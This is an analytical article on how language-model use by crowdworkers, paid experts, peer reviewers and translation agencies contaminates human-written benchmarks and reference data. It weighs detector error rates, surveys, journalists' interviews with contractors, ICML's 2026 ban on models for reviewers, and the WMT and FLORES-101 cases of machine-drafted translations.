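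| Model used as detector | Flagged in 2021 surveys | Flagged in 2023–24 surveys | Minimum *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 6.2% | 30.6% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.9% | 38.6% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 55.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 42.3% | 53.7% | 20% |

The raw flag rates for the later surveys range from 31% to 56%, which would be a serious disagreement if each were an estimate of *e*. The correction narrows the range to 20–32%. Zhang, Katoh and Pei emphasise the uncorrected 30.55% from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model with the fewest false positives.

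Some answers almost certainly came from a language model. One worker submitted a reply that began "I'd be glad to assist" and asked what the question was.

The correction only works if the detector makes mistakes at the same rate in the new texts as in the old ones. That is doubtful here, because GPT-3.5-Turbo's false-positive rate was 1% in one of the 2021 surveys and 14% in another. GPT-4 flagged 42% of the 2021 answers on average but 32% in a survey from 2023, for which the formula gives a negative estimate of language model use. A negative estimate is clearly wrong, but a false-positive rate that is off by a few points will usually give a plausible one, so the error is harder to notice.

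The classifier flagged 9% of the Prolific summaries by workers who hadn't pasted anything. Some of those workers may have retyped a chatbot's answer. If none did, the classifier's false-positive rate was about 9%. With that rate and a detection rate of 97%, the estimated share of Prolific summaries written with a language model would fall from about a third to 28%.

Zhang, Katoh and Pei also had language models answer each survey question in advance, then looked for close matches among the workers' answers. At the strictest setting, this method flagged 0.2% of the 2021 answers and 2.1% of the later ones. The method rarely flags human writing, but nobody knows how much model-written text it misses, so 2.1% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how much the workers used models.

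### What crowdworkers say about themselves

Asking people directly avoids detector errors. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants from an online research platform said they used language models to help them answer open-ended questions. According to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), the survey covered about 800 people on Prolific, and the researchers promised that admitting to using a model would not affect anyone's eligibility for future studies. The most common reason people gave was needing help to express their thoughts. Many also said they used a model when the instructions were unclear.

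The 34% is the share of people who ever use a model for such answers, whereas the one-third estimates from 2023 concern the share of texts in one task, so the 34% does not confirm them. About two-thirds of the participants said they never used a model this way, about a quarter said they did sometimes, and fewer than 10% said they did very frequently. If, for example, 25% of people used a model for one answer in five and 9% used it for four answers in five, only about 12% of all answers would be assisted.

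Self-reports can also be too low. In the second Prolific experiment of 2023, 15.8% of the workers who faced no restrictions admitted using a model, while the classifier's estimate was 27.6%. The researchers also applied two strict tests to all 720 workers. One flagged workers who finished faster than anyone could plausibly read and type, and the other flagged those whose pasted text had the extra blank lines that ChatGPT's web page could add. Only 11 of the 31 flagged workers admitted using a model, although the questionnaire promised that they would be paid whatever they answered.

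An expert who has signed a statement that no model was involved has more to lose by admitting that they used one than these workers did, so a low rate of admissions among experts would be weak evidence that little of the test set is contaminated.

### Measurements from 2025

More recent studies record what people do in the browser. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or who admitted using a model. One participant pasted text containing the words "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's interface, and deleted those words before submitting.

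Xu and Malkin flagged 4 of 50 people (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (83.7%) on Mechanical Turk, using the same survey and entry requirements. None of their 150 Prolific participants, across three versions of the survey, admitted using a model. On Mechanical Turk 38.8% did, though Xu and Malkin suspect some of them were ticking boxes at random.

The flagged answers had the same mix of qualities as the flagged summaries of 2023. They typically covered four themes, compared with one for other answers, but were more similar to each other. Xu and Malkin also asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people flagged across the main versions of the survey, 16 named a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153. If crowdworkers had been writing test questions, their choice of topics could have been skewed in a similar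 way.

Xu and Malkin could not independently verify who had used a model. The samples are also small, and four people out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of them were working together or were the same operation under several names. The Mechanical Turk figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary crowdworker uses a chatbot, though it is good evidence that text from Mechanical Turk is unreliable.

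*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* has a much larger sample from Prolific, with 928 people in three studies between May and July 2025. The researchers flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer, then checked each case by hand. About 9% of participants submitted text they could not have typed, despite measures to deter this. That figure may include people who got help from another person or a website. The flagged participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

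Two studies put the rate on Prolific at 8–9% in 2025, compared with about a third in 2023. The difference is not good evidence that use has fallen. Workers were probably more tempted to use a model in 2023, because summarising a medical abstract is harder than giving an opinion about drones. The larger of the 2025 studies also tried to deter model use, while the workers in the 2023 study had no such warning. Logs of typing and pasting miss people who read an answer off a phone and retype it. In May 2025, Prolific introduced a check for participants who use AI on open-ended questions, which may have discouraged some of them.

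Estimates also depend on what is counted as language model use. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) report that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. People copy and paste for many reasons, so this figure is an upper limit on the share who used a chatbot that way. Repeating the 2023 summarising task with today's workers would be the simplest way to tell whether use has changed.

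### Automated respondents

A separate debate concerns surveys completed entirely by AI agents, which are programs that operate a web browser by themselves. In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that such an agent could complete online surveys and pass the usual quality checks. He called this a potential existential threat to online survey research. His experiment did not measure how many agents were completing surveys in practice.

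Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues tried to measure how common AI agents are in online samples in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a study that Prolific paid for. They recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from 10 platforms. Gordon told Retraction Watch in April 2026 (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers and about 16% of the 400 from Mechanical Turk. A revised summary of the study gives 11–16% for Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere.

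Even the responses flagged on Mechanical Turk may not have come from language models. These responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, as one would expect from the simple scripts that have filled in online surveys for decades. When the researchers had three AI agents take the survey, the agents did better than people on nearly every measure.

Westwood, who had declined an invitation to join the study, told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the result. He also objected that nobody can verify the result, because Prolific has not given outside researchers access to its detection tool. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. The other authors said the company had not paid them.

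The objection about access is more serious. In a pilot test, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. With no errors in 124 cases, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so every flag outside Mechanical Turk could be a mistake. The rate of missed cases is more uncertain. The pilot used four commercial products and one agent that Prolific had built, and catching those doesn't show that the tool would catch an agent designed to evade detection. Only outsiders with access to the tool could test that convincingly.

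The financial stake deserves some weight, but it hasn't always led to flattering results. Gordon and David Rothschild, a former adviser to Prolific, also co-wrote the follow-up study that attributed about a third of the summaries on Prolific to models.

Gordon and Rothschild have criticised Westwood's evidence in turn. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also object that nobody can check Westwood's main claims because he withheld his code. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected their reply. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, described the threat in an open letter as "more hypothetical than empirical" for now.

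*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another study from 2026, found higher rates. It used a different set of tests on seven platforms, where between 6% and 41% of participants failed, compared with 2.4% of people who took the same tests in person. If the tests catch every agent, the prevalence formula gives agent rates of roughly 4% to 40%. However, people answering at home for money may be less attentive than people in a room with a researcher, so more of the failures may be human. Both studies found large differences between platforms, with few automated respondents on some.

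The figure of under 1% for automated respondents and the 2023 estimates of one-third for model-written summaries could both be true of the same platform, because the 2023 estimates concern people who use a chatbot to write their text. A person who opens a survey, asks ChatGPT for an answer and pastes it in is not an automated respondent, and a tool that looks for automated respondents should let that person through. Gordon and colleagues saw signs of people using models on open-ended or difficult questions, which they describe as consistent with earlier work on tasks without preventive measures. Prolific has a separate check for each kind of behaviour.

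A data vendor for an expert-written test set may verify each expert's identity and qualifications. These checks make it unlikely that a program is posing as a physician, but they do not prevent a real physician from pasting in a chatbot's draft.

### What researchers do with suspect text

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, including 58 who had done so to evaluate model output. Of the 100, 44 had noticed model-written responses in their data. Among those with more than five years of experience collecting such answers, 60% had noticed them. Less experienced researchers may have overlooked some cases, or people who run more studies may simply have more chances to find one.

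Of the 44 researchers who noticed model-written responses, 57% removed at least some of them and 27% kept some with a label. Another 14% kept them without a label, so later users of those data sets can't tell which answers a model wrote. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey about crowdworkers' use of AI, which the instructions did not forbid.

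## What is known about paid experts

The estimate that models wrote about a third of crowdworkers' summaries in 2023 is a poor guide to how often physicians or lawyers use them, because these professionals work on different terms. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes how brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier hire coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train and evaluate models for companies including OpenAI and Meta, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Someone earning that much has more to lose by breaking the rules than a crowdworker paid $1 for a summary. But some of these professionals took the work after a layoff and others do it on top of a full-time job, so tiredness or worry about losing the income could still lead them to use a chatbot.

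*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study with 48,340 respondents in which roughly half of employees reported using AI in ways that violated their organisation's policy. Over half said they had concealed their use of AI and presented its output as their own. These employees weren't writing tests, so the study shows only that having a professional job doesn't by itself make people follow such rules.

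### What contractors have told journalists

In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology news site 404 Media on contractors who were removed from OpenAI projects for using AI to do the work. Three contractors spoke to Cox anonymously. One said that people use AI "all the time" and that nothing else gets a contractor removed as quickly. A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

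Cox quotes written rules for contractors who check other contractors' work. The rules forbid reviewers to use AI in any form, including Grammarly and AI translation. They also forbid detectors such as GPTZero as unreliable and tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead. Reviewers must not tell the people they check why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide. The signs they look for include repetitive words, heavy use of em-dashes and very fast work, all of which a careful user can avoid.

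Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. A spokesperson told Cox that Mercor's contracts strictly prohibit language models, that the company invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. The spokesperson didn't say how many people Mercor has removed.

Cox gives the most detail about rating and criticising ChatGPT's replies to real users. This work isn't test writing, but a written criticism of an answer has a lot in common with a grading criterion.

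In 2026, New Scientist published similar interviews with AI trainers under false names, which HuffPost Greece summarised. One of them, "Alice", said that every company she had worked for had clear rules against using AI and tried to catch people who did, but she didn't think they could stop it. She felt no guilt about using ChatGPT and told it to avoid the usual signs of model-written text. She thought companies that want good data should offer better contracts.

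"Bob" broke the ban on using chatbots before he was promoted to a job catching others who did the same. His employer was Outlier, according to excerpts reposted by Infrapink, a forum user. Software there took screenshots of workers' desktops at random moments, and Bob checked them for chatbots in other tabs, minimised windows and telltale folder names. He said that management went back and forth between mild tolerance and an outright ban.

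The account of "Carol" comes closest to test writing. She began by asking a model to check her work against the project's guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, she found it easier to run everything through a model. Many of her current projects involve inventing scenarios, and she uses one model to help with the scenario and another to help with the accompanying files. It is unclear whether her scenarios end up in training data or in tests, but a scenario with supporting files is a common format for professional test items. She said she used models to avoid mistakes, so employers who become stricter about errors could end up with more model-assisted writing.

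These accounts are good evidence that some paid trainers use models despite a ban. They can't show how many do, partly because journalists look for people with a story to tell. One of Cox's sources said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. If a company removed 100 people from a project of 10,000, its contractors would often hear about removals, even though only 1% of the workforce had been removed. The number who used a model without being noticed could be anywhere from zero to several thousand.

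Models can deteriorate badly when they are trained only on model-written text, but Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that even 10% human data is enough to prevent this. The same mixture would ruin a test, because 90% of the score would come from assisted items.

One case doesn't depend on anonymous sources. Annotators for *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) chose which of two model-written research plans they preferred. During a pilot, the researchers caught one annotator using a language model. They then added warnings and hidden traps to the instructions and had the annotation service enforce a strict ban. The annotators were judging plans rather than writing test items, but the case shows that people doing specialised work for a research team can use language models, even in a small pilot.

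### What researchers notice

Velutharambath and colleagues note that some research teams avoid the problem with crowdworkers by using experts, or themselves, as evaluators. Their own survey is about crowdworkers. In it, 44 of 100 researchers had noticed model-written responses, which could mean one answer in a thousand or half the data. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of crowdworkers' responses are model-written, let alone what share of experts' are.

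The survey is more useful for showing how researchers detect model use. Of those 44 researchers, 41 had expected some model use and 31 had taken precautions. The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each named by 28 researchers. Nine had workers who volunteered that they had used an AI tool, and only five used automatic detectors.

These clues would probably be less helpful to a buyer of expert text, because experts are expected to write fluent, orderly prose and an expert paid by the hour has no reason to submit work suspiciously early. A benchmark team that has noticed no model-assisted writing may have failed to recognise it, as may have happened to the less experienced researchers in the survey.

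### Peer review as a measured case

Peer review is the best-measured example of specialists writing reasoned judgments, with figures from two of the largest machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML. The reviewers are experts in a fairly broad sense. Among respondents who gave their position in the survey by Kim, Deng and colleagues, about 37% were doctoral students and 33% were faculty.

Liang and colleagues, cited by Kim, Deng and colleagues, estimated that models could have substantially modified 6.5–16.9% of the review text at several computer science conferences. More recent figures are higher. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran a detector made by the company Pangram on the reviews for ICLR 2026. It classed 15,899 reviews as fully model-written and detected some model involvement in over half. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*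 (2026), which reuses these labels, counts 75,800 reviews in total, so the detector classed 21% as fully model-written. The older estimate is a share of text and Emi's is a share of reviews, so comparing them doesn't give a precise measure of growth.

Much of this use may have been within the rules. Responding to complaints about model-written reviews, ICLR said that reviewers who use a model must disclose it and are responsible for its output. Emi adds that help with spelling and grammar was acceptable, but having a model write a whole review could breach the conference's code of ethics.

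Pangram sells the detector, so a striking result is good publicity for it. However, Emi sensibly checked the detector on ICLR's reviews from 2022, which predate ChatGPT. It wrongly found light editing in about one review in 1,000 and heavier editing in fewer, and it classed none as fully model-written. At those rates, it would wrongly flag about 100 of the 75,800 reviews.

The boundary between "edited" and "fully generated" is less certain. Kim, Deng and colleagues also cite Saha and colleagues, who tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that the detectors often classed human reviews as model-written when a model had only polished them. Some of the 21% may therefore be reviews that a person wrote and a model reworded.

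### What reviewers did under a ban

ICML 2026 is more informative about expert test sets because it banned language models for many of its reviewers, much as Wang and colleagues did for ProfBench. Authors could require their paper's reviewers to use no model. Other papers could have reviewers who were allowed to use models to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

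Kim, Deng and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously in July 2026, ran Pangram's detector on a sample of reviews, and reported the results of the conference's own check, which used instructions hidden in the papers.

| Measure | Models banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who said they had used a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 47.8% | 63.0% |
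| Reviews that the conference's own check flagged | about 1.5% | about 2.9% |

The detector's figures are grouped by the paper's policy. Some reviewers of papers in the right-hand column were banned from using a model, so 63.0% probably understates the share among reviewers who were allowed to use one.

The 22.5% is based on 732 survey responses, in which 165 reviewers admitted breaking the ban. Only about 7% of the conference's reviewers took part, and those who had broken the rules may have been less willing to respond. The conference also excluded the 1–2% of reviewers it had already caught. Some people may have responded because they had strong opinions about AI, whether for or against. Reviewers with the top award for good reviewing were overrepresented, but adjusting for this only raised the figure to 23.3%.

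Pangram's figure is about twice as high. By the prevalence formula, the gap is hard to explain by detector errors alone. If models helped with 22.5% of the reviews under the ban and the detector caught all of them, it would also have to flag about a third of the human-written reviews by mistake to reach 47.8%. If it missed some of the assisted reviews, it would have to flag even more human-written ones. On old reviews, Emi measured a rate of only one mistaken flag in 1,000.

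So either reviewers underreported their use, or many of them didn't think what they had done counted as using a model. The ban made an exception for inadvertent use in tools such as spelling and grammar checkers, some of which now rewrite whole sentences. A reviewer who accepted those rewrites could honestly answer "no" and still submit text that looks model-written. Human writing may also have become more like chatbot writing since 2022, which would make the old error rate too low. It seems reasonable to estimate that between a fifth and a half of these reviews are contaminated, with the top of the range including many that a model only polished.

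ICML's own check caught far less. It could only find reviewers who gave the paper to a model and left particular phrases from the model's output in their review. The check was designed to make false accusations almost impossible, and the conference used it to reject 497 papers by 398 reviewers who had broken the ban. But it flagged only 1.5% of reviews written under the ban, while 22.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted breaking it. A vendor that removes everyone it can prove used AI may likewise catch only a small fraction of those who did.

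Still, the ban had an effect. The conference randomly assigned policies to a group of reviewers who were willing to work under either one. Pangram classed 48.2% of the reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% when limited use was allowed. Among reviewers who said they had not used a model and explained why, 61.7% mentioned the policy. A ban on models in a test-writing contract probably reduces model-assisted writing too.

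Limits on how reviewers could use models were also hard to enforce. Of the reviewers with limited permission, 36.5% reported doing something the policy explicitly forbade. About 24% asked a model for feedback, questions or edge cases, and 16% had it draft an outline or parts of the review. Another 23% had a model expand their notes into full text, which the policy didn't mention. Reviewers blamed heavy workloads, lack of time and uncertainty about what was allowed. One said the model had sometimes influenced them to change their final judgment. Some experts writing for a benchmark that allows models only for wording might also go beyond that limit.

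### Whether assistance changed the judgments

Emi found that scores rose with the amount of model involvement in a review, and inferred that reviewers were delegating their judgment as well as their writing. Abdulhai and colleagues give average scores of 4.43 for model-written ICLR reviews and 4.13 for human-written ones, a gap of 0.3 points, though their paper elsewhere reports a gap of a full point. Neither comparison controls for who the reviewers were, and people who have a model write their reviews may already be less engaged or more lenient.

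Kim, Deng and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning policies at random, and found practically no effect on scores. On papers reviewed by people from both randomly assigned groups, the average difference was 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.07. This doesn't contradict the ICLR result, because the policies changed behaviour only modestly. The share of reviews classed as human-written differed by about 13 percentage points. If a model's involvement raised a score by 0.3 points, as at ICLR, that change in the mix would move the average by only about 0.04 points, which the experiment couldn't distinguish from zero. (The two conferences use different scales, so this is a rough comparison.)

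Average scores can also stay the same while the reasons for them change, and the reasons matter more for a rubric. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that AI reviewers have less diverse perspectives than human reviewers.

### How far reviewing resembles test writing

Several differences suggest that paid test writers use models less than reviewers do. Machine-learning researchers work with language models all day, which many physicians and lawyers don't. Reviewing is normally unpaid, and some of ICML's reviewers had to serve because they had submitted a paper, whereas ProfBench's annotators chose the work and earned an hourly rate. Vendors can also take screenshots of a contractor's desktop, but a conference can't see how a reviewer works.

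Other differences suggest that paid experts may be more likely than reviewers to use a language model. A reviewer whom ICML caught could lose a paper that took months of work, a much heavier penalty for a researcher than losing a side job. Reviewers also belong to the community they are judging and have some interest in its health, while a contractor may never learn what the text is for. The contractor's writing can also be more tedious. ICML reviews averaged about 3,500 characters, or less than two pages, while a ProfBench task needed up to 60 criteria with a written justification for each.

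It isn't clear which of these differences matter most, so the ICML figures can't be applied directly to test sets. But they weaken the argument that experts can be trusted to work unaided because of their expertise. The ICML reviewers were specialists who had been explicitly told not to use a model, were reminded on every paper and could be punished for using one, yet more than a fifth of those surveyed admitted doing so.

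### What benchmark publishers record

The remaining evidence is in the papers that describe how researchers built their data sets. The clearest rule is the ban Wang and colleagues set for ProfBench. They also asked annotators to explain briefly how they came up with each task, which encourages original work, though a chatbot could write the explanation too. The annotators averaged just over five years' experience after their highest degree, and the tasks had to be difficult for the best models of July 2025, so they were probably more tempted to use a chatbot for the criteria than for the tasks.

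By contrast, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) openly uses a model's rubric. Its reference solutions derive from instructors' material. To test the rubric, the researchers had human graders write their own rubrics and scores before judging the model's version. This order matters because graders who have already committed to their own criteria are more likely to notice what the model left out. The graders endorsed the model's rubric, and its scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 with theirs.

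Experts in the same exercise differed from each other. Their rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two graders' rubrics for the same question typically differed by 3.6 criteria. The human scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%. Such differences could account for part of the gap between model-written and expert-written rubrics, although the detailed comparison covers only ten assignments.

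The table below sets these rules beside those of four other data sets.

| Data set | Rule on language models | What its makers checked or counted |
|---|---|---|
| ProfBench, by Wang and colleagues | Banned at every stage | Quality of the criteria, 41.4% of which needed improvement at some stage |
| Annotations for *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* | Strictly banned after a pilot | Model use by annotators, with one caught in the pilot |
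| The clinical test by Ismail and colleagues | Golden answers presented as clinicians' work | Structure, clinical soundness and grading, but not how clinicians produced the text |
| PRBench | Open models write the replies in conversations of several turns | Leakage, using a private set |
| RPC-Bench | Models openly revise questions and answers | Who made each revision (models made 81% of question revisions) |
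| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | A model openly writes the rubric | Experts' agreement with the rubric |

A team that was looking for model use found the only recorded violation. The other checks mostly assess the quality of the text, and model-assisted text can easily pass them. Because RPC-Bench uses a model openly, it can report who made its revisions, while a benchmark that bans models has to find out whether anyone broke the ban.

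Even a reliable count of rule-breakers wouldn't give the contaminated share. Suppose, only as an illustration, that ProfBench's 38 annotators had behaved like the ICML reviewers who answered the survey. Eight or nine of them would have used a model at some point. If everyone had written the same number of criteria and those eight or nine had used a model for a tenth of theirs, *e* would be about 2%. If they had used it for all of theirs, *e* would be over 20%. An *e* of 2% would hardly affect most comparisons between models, but one over 20% could reverse a close comparison.

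Nobody appears to have measured and published how much of an expert-written benchmark is contaminated. Measuring this would require either a detector with known error rates on the same kind of text, such as criteria that physicians wrote before ChatGPT existed, or a record of how the experts worked. For now, a developer who relies on one of these test sets has no good reason to assume that *e* is either zero or a third.

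## Translation test sets that turned out to be machine-drafted

The best-documented cases of authoring contamination come from machine translation, where test sets pair source texts with professional reference translations. The machine drafts came from translation systems, not chatbots, and the undisclosed cases all predate ChatGPT. But the writers were paid experts and the affected text was reference answers, so these cases are more like a contaminated answer key or rubric than the studies of crowdworkers are.

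Translations are also easier to check for machine drafting than most expert writing, because an investigator can run the source text through a suspected system and compare the output with the reference translation.

Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in a system's translation also appear in the reference translation. Scores run from 0 to 100, with a penalty for translations that are too short. If a translator produces the reference by correcting a machine's draft and keeps most of its wording, that machine will get a high BLEU score.

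### The English–Czech test of 2020

WMT hired a professional agency to translate 130 English news stories into Czech for its 2020 competition. It told the agency to work from scratch and warned, "We can detect post-editing so will reject translations that are post-edited." The organisers noticed nothing wrong and used the agency's text as the official reference.

Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021), in *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, showed that most of the sentences were corrected output from Online-B, an anonymised online translation system entered in the competition. The agency acknowledged this after their investigation.

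Online-B had the highest BLEU score of all the machine systems, although human raters preferred another system, CUNI-DocTransformer. This mismatch raised suspicions about the test set, and two professional translators were then hired to translate all of it again.

| Measure | Online-B | CUNI-DocTransformer | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU against the agency's reference | 41.11 | 35.88 | Online-B by 5.23 |
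| BLEU against the first new reference | 31.08 | 36.50 | CUNI by 5.42 |
| BLEU against the second new reference | 26.39 | 30.17 | CUNI by 3.78 |
| WMT's human raters, out of 100 | 70.5 | 82.8 | CUNI by 12.3 |
| A second group of human raters, out of 10 | 5.62 | 7.39 | CUNI by 1.77 |

CUNI-DocTransformer scored about the same against the agency's reference as against the first new one, which suggests that the two were about equally hard to match for a system that had helped write neither. Online-B scored 10 points higher against the agency's reference than against the first new one. Relative to CUNI-DocTransformer, it gained almost 11 points from the agency's text, or 9 when compared with the second new reference. That was more than enough to meet the condition for a ranking to flip.

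One of the investigators, Popel, had built CUNI-DocTransformer and so had an interest in showing that Online-B's lead was false. The agency's admission largely removes the concern about bias, and both groups of human raters agreed with the new references.

### Finding the post-edited documents

To find out which documents the agency had post-edited, Kloudová and colleagues calculated a score for each one:

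detection score = BLEU of Online-B − BLEU of CUNI-DocTransformer, both against the agency's reference

Overlap with a single system proves little, because some news stories are so straightforward that any competent translator or system will word them similarly. The second term accounts for this by subtracting another good system's overlap, which works as long as the translator couldn't have used that system too. As far as the researchers knew, CUNI-DocTransformer was not online when the agency did the work.

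The score was positive for 104 of the 130 documents, or 80%. This is only a rough estimate of the contaminated share, *e*, because an independent translation will sometimes happen to be closer to Online-B. The researchers didn't report how often this happened with their two new translations, which would have given a false-positive rate. It probably happened in a minority of documents, since CUNI-DocTransformer was clearly closer to both new translations overall.

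The method can also miss post-editing. The researchers found signs of it in some documents whose scores were too low to be convincing. They found none in the three documents with the most negative scores. Online-B had translated those three badly, so the translator may have discarded the drafts or rewritten them beyond recognition.

A second formula needs extra human translations instead of another system:

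detection score = overlap of the agency's text with Online-B − its overlap with the two new translations

It put the documents in a similar order. Both formulas require the investigator to suspect a particular system and have its output. Detection is much harder without a text to compare. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 each recognised at most 30% of machine translations into English when given no labelled examples.

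The researchers were surprised that in 96 of the 130 documents, Online-B's raw output was closer to the two new human translations than the agency's corrected version was. The post-editor may have changed wording to hide where the draft came from, or may have made the text less literal while the other translators stayed close to the English. A reference that differs from other human translations may therefore still have started as a machine draft.

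### Inherited errors

The most persuasive evidence is in the mistakes. Two translators working separately will often choose the same correct phrase, but they are unlikely to make the same odd error. Kloudová and colleagues examined the 27 sentences with the most overlap with Online-B and found several errors that the agency's text had inherited:

- The company name "Endeavor Group Holdings" became "Endeavour" in both texts.
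- In an article about police, both texts translated "officers" with a Czech word for commissioned officers.
- An invitation to a "Taco Tuesday" dinner at someone's mansion became, in Online-B's version, a dinner near the mansion. The post-editor only added a preposition, which made "Taco Tuesday" sound like the name of a restaurant.

Each of these shared errors raises Online-B's BLEU score. The researchers chose these sentences for their high overlap, so the examples show that errors survived but not how often.

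The post-editor also introduced errors. Online-B's output correctly gave a quantity as "approximately" 3 billion cubic feet at the start of 2019, but the post-editor changed "approximately" to "current", which contradicts the article.

### Why the human ratings were unaffected

WMT's official ranking did not depend on the reference, because raters compared each translation with the English source. They scored the agency's text among the competing systems' translations without knowing which one it was, and gave it 85.6 out of 100, significantly more than any machine system.

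The second group of raters, 18 people hired by Kloudová and colleagues, also preferred the agency's text to Online-B's. On a ten-point scale, the post-editor had improved fluency by 2.70 points and faithfulness to the source by 2.23. The reference was better than any of the machine translations, so a buyer who checked only its quality would have had no reason to reject it, even though it wasn't independent of Online-B's output.

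At the 2019 competition, human raters for German–English saw a reference translation. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) argues that this may inflate the scores of translations that resemble the reference, and could have helped the best machine system appear equal to a human translator. Under that procedure, a post-edited reference might have distorted the human ratings as well as the BLEU scores.

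### A probable second case in 2021

WMT had a similar problem a year later with English–German, which initially had two references, A and B. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2021) report in *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task* that reference B overlapped heavily with the output of a competing system, Online-W, and was most likely a post-edited version of it. They report no admission and no errors carried over from Online-W, so this case is less certain than the Czech one.

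Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and the researchers converted these into an average penalty per segment, where lower is better. Reference B scored 0.80, better than every machine system, including Online-W at 1.46. Reference A scored 1.22, worse than two of the machine systems. If the organisers had chosen by quality alone, they would have kept Reference B, which was probably post-edited, over Reference A.

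Instead, Microsoft and Google paid for two more references, C and D, which had the lowest penalties (0.48 and 0.52). Freitag, Rei and colleagues used C as the main reference and left B out of the comparisons. Elsewhere in the paper, they give another reason for leaving B out, which is that it was very similar to C. If B was close to both Online-W and C, then C may also contain some of Online-W's wording.

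### Copying in FLORES-101

The agencies that translated FLORES-101, a much larger test set, also submitted machine output despite a ban. Facebook AI Research had professionals translate 3,001 sentences from English Wikipedia and related sites into 101 languages (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021, *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*). Many of these languages have few professional translators, so the quality of the whole test in one language could depend on a handful of people.

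In a pilot, the researchers tried five automatic checks on the translations. The checks looked for the wrong language, copies of the English source, unusual length, poor fluency and copies of the output of public translation engines. Copying from engines was the most significant problem of the five, although the guidelines clearly forbade using an engine. (In the later human reviews, which looked for errors rather than copying, mistranslation was the largest category.)

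The researchers measured copying with spBLEU, a version of BLEU that compares fragments of words so that it works in any language. If two engines, A and B, both supported a language, a sentence counted as a copy of A when

spBLEU with A > 50, and spBLEU with A − spBLEU with B > 20

If only one engine supported the language, a sentence counted as a copy when it scored above 50. The researchers based these thresholds on scores from tens of languages. If more than 10% of a set's sentences counted as copies, the agency had to retranslate the set before any human reviewed its quality.

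The second condition does the same job as the second term in the Czech formula. It keeps the check from flagging a sentence as copied when everyone translates it in much the same way. It also lets some real copies through. For example, a sentence that scores 85 with engine A and 70 with engine B is almost certainly copied or lightly edited, but it passes because the two engines agree too closely. Languages with only one engine lack this safeguard, so an easy sentence could fail even if a person translated it unaided.

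The check is designed to catch near-copies, and a careful post-editor could probably get past it. Overall, the agency's Czech reference at WMT scored 41 BLEU against Online-B and 36 against the other system, well below both thresholds. Individual sentences would score higher or lower, and BLEU and spBLEU are not on quite the same scale, but much of the Czech post-editing would probably have passed. A language could also pass with up to 10% of its sentences flagged, or about 300 of the 3,001.

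Altogether, 45 languages needed retranslation, with one extra round on average and three at most. Copying was one reason, but an agency also had to retranslate if its work failed another automatic check or scored below 90 out of 100 in the human review. Goyal and colleagues do not say how many languages failed for each reason, so the number retranslated because of copying could be anything from a few to 45. They show the scores of one language with clear signs of copying, where many sentences scored between 80 and 100 against a commercial engine.

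The researchers say only that the checks reduced copying, so a system tested on FLORES-101 may still have an advantage in some languages if it is related to the engine that translators used.

### Training and testing on post-edits

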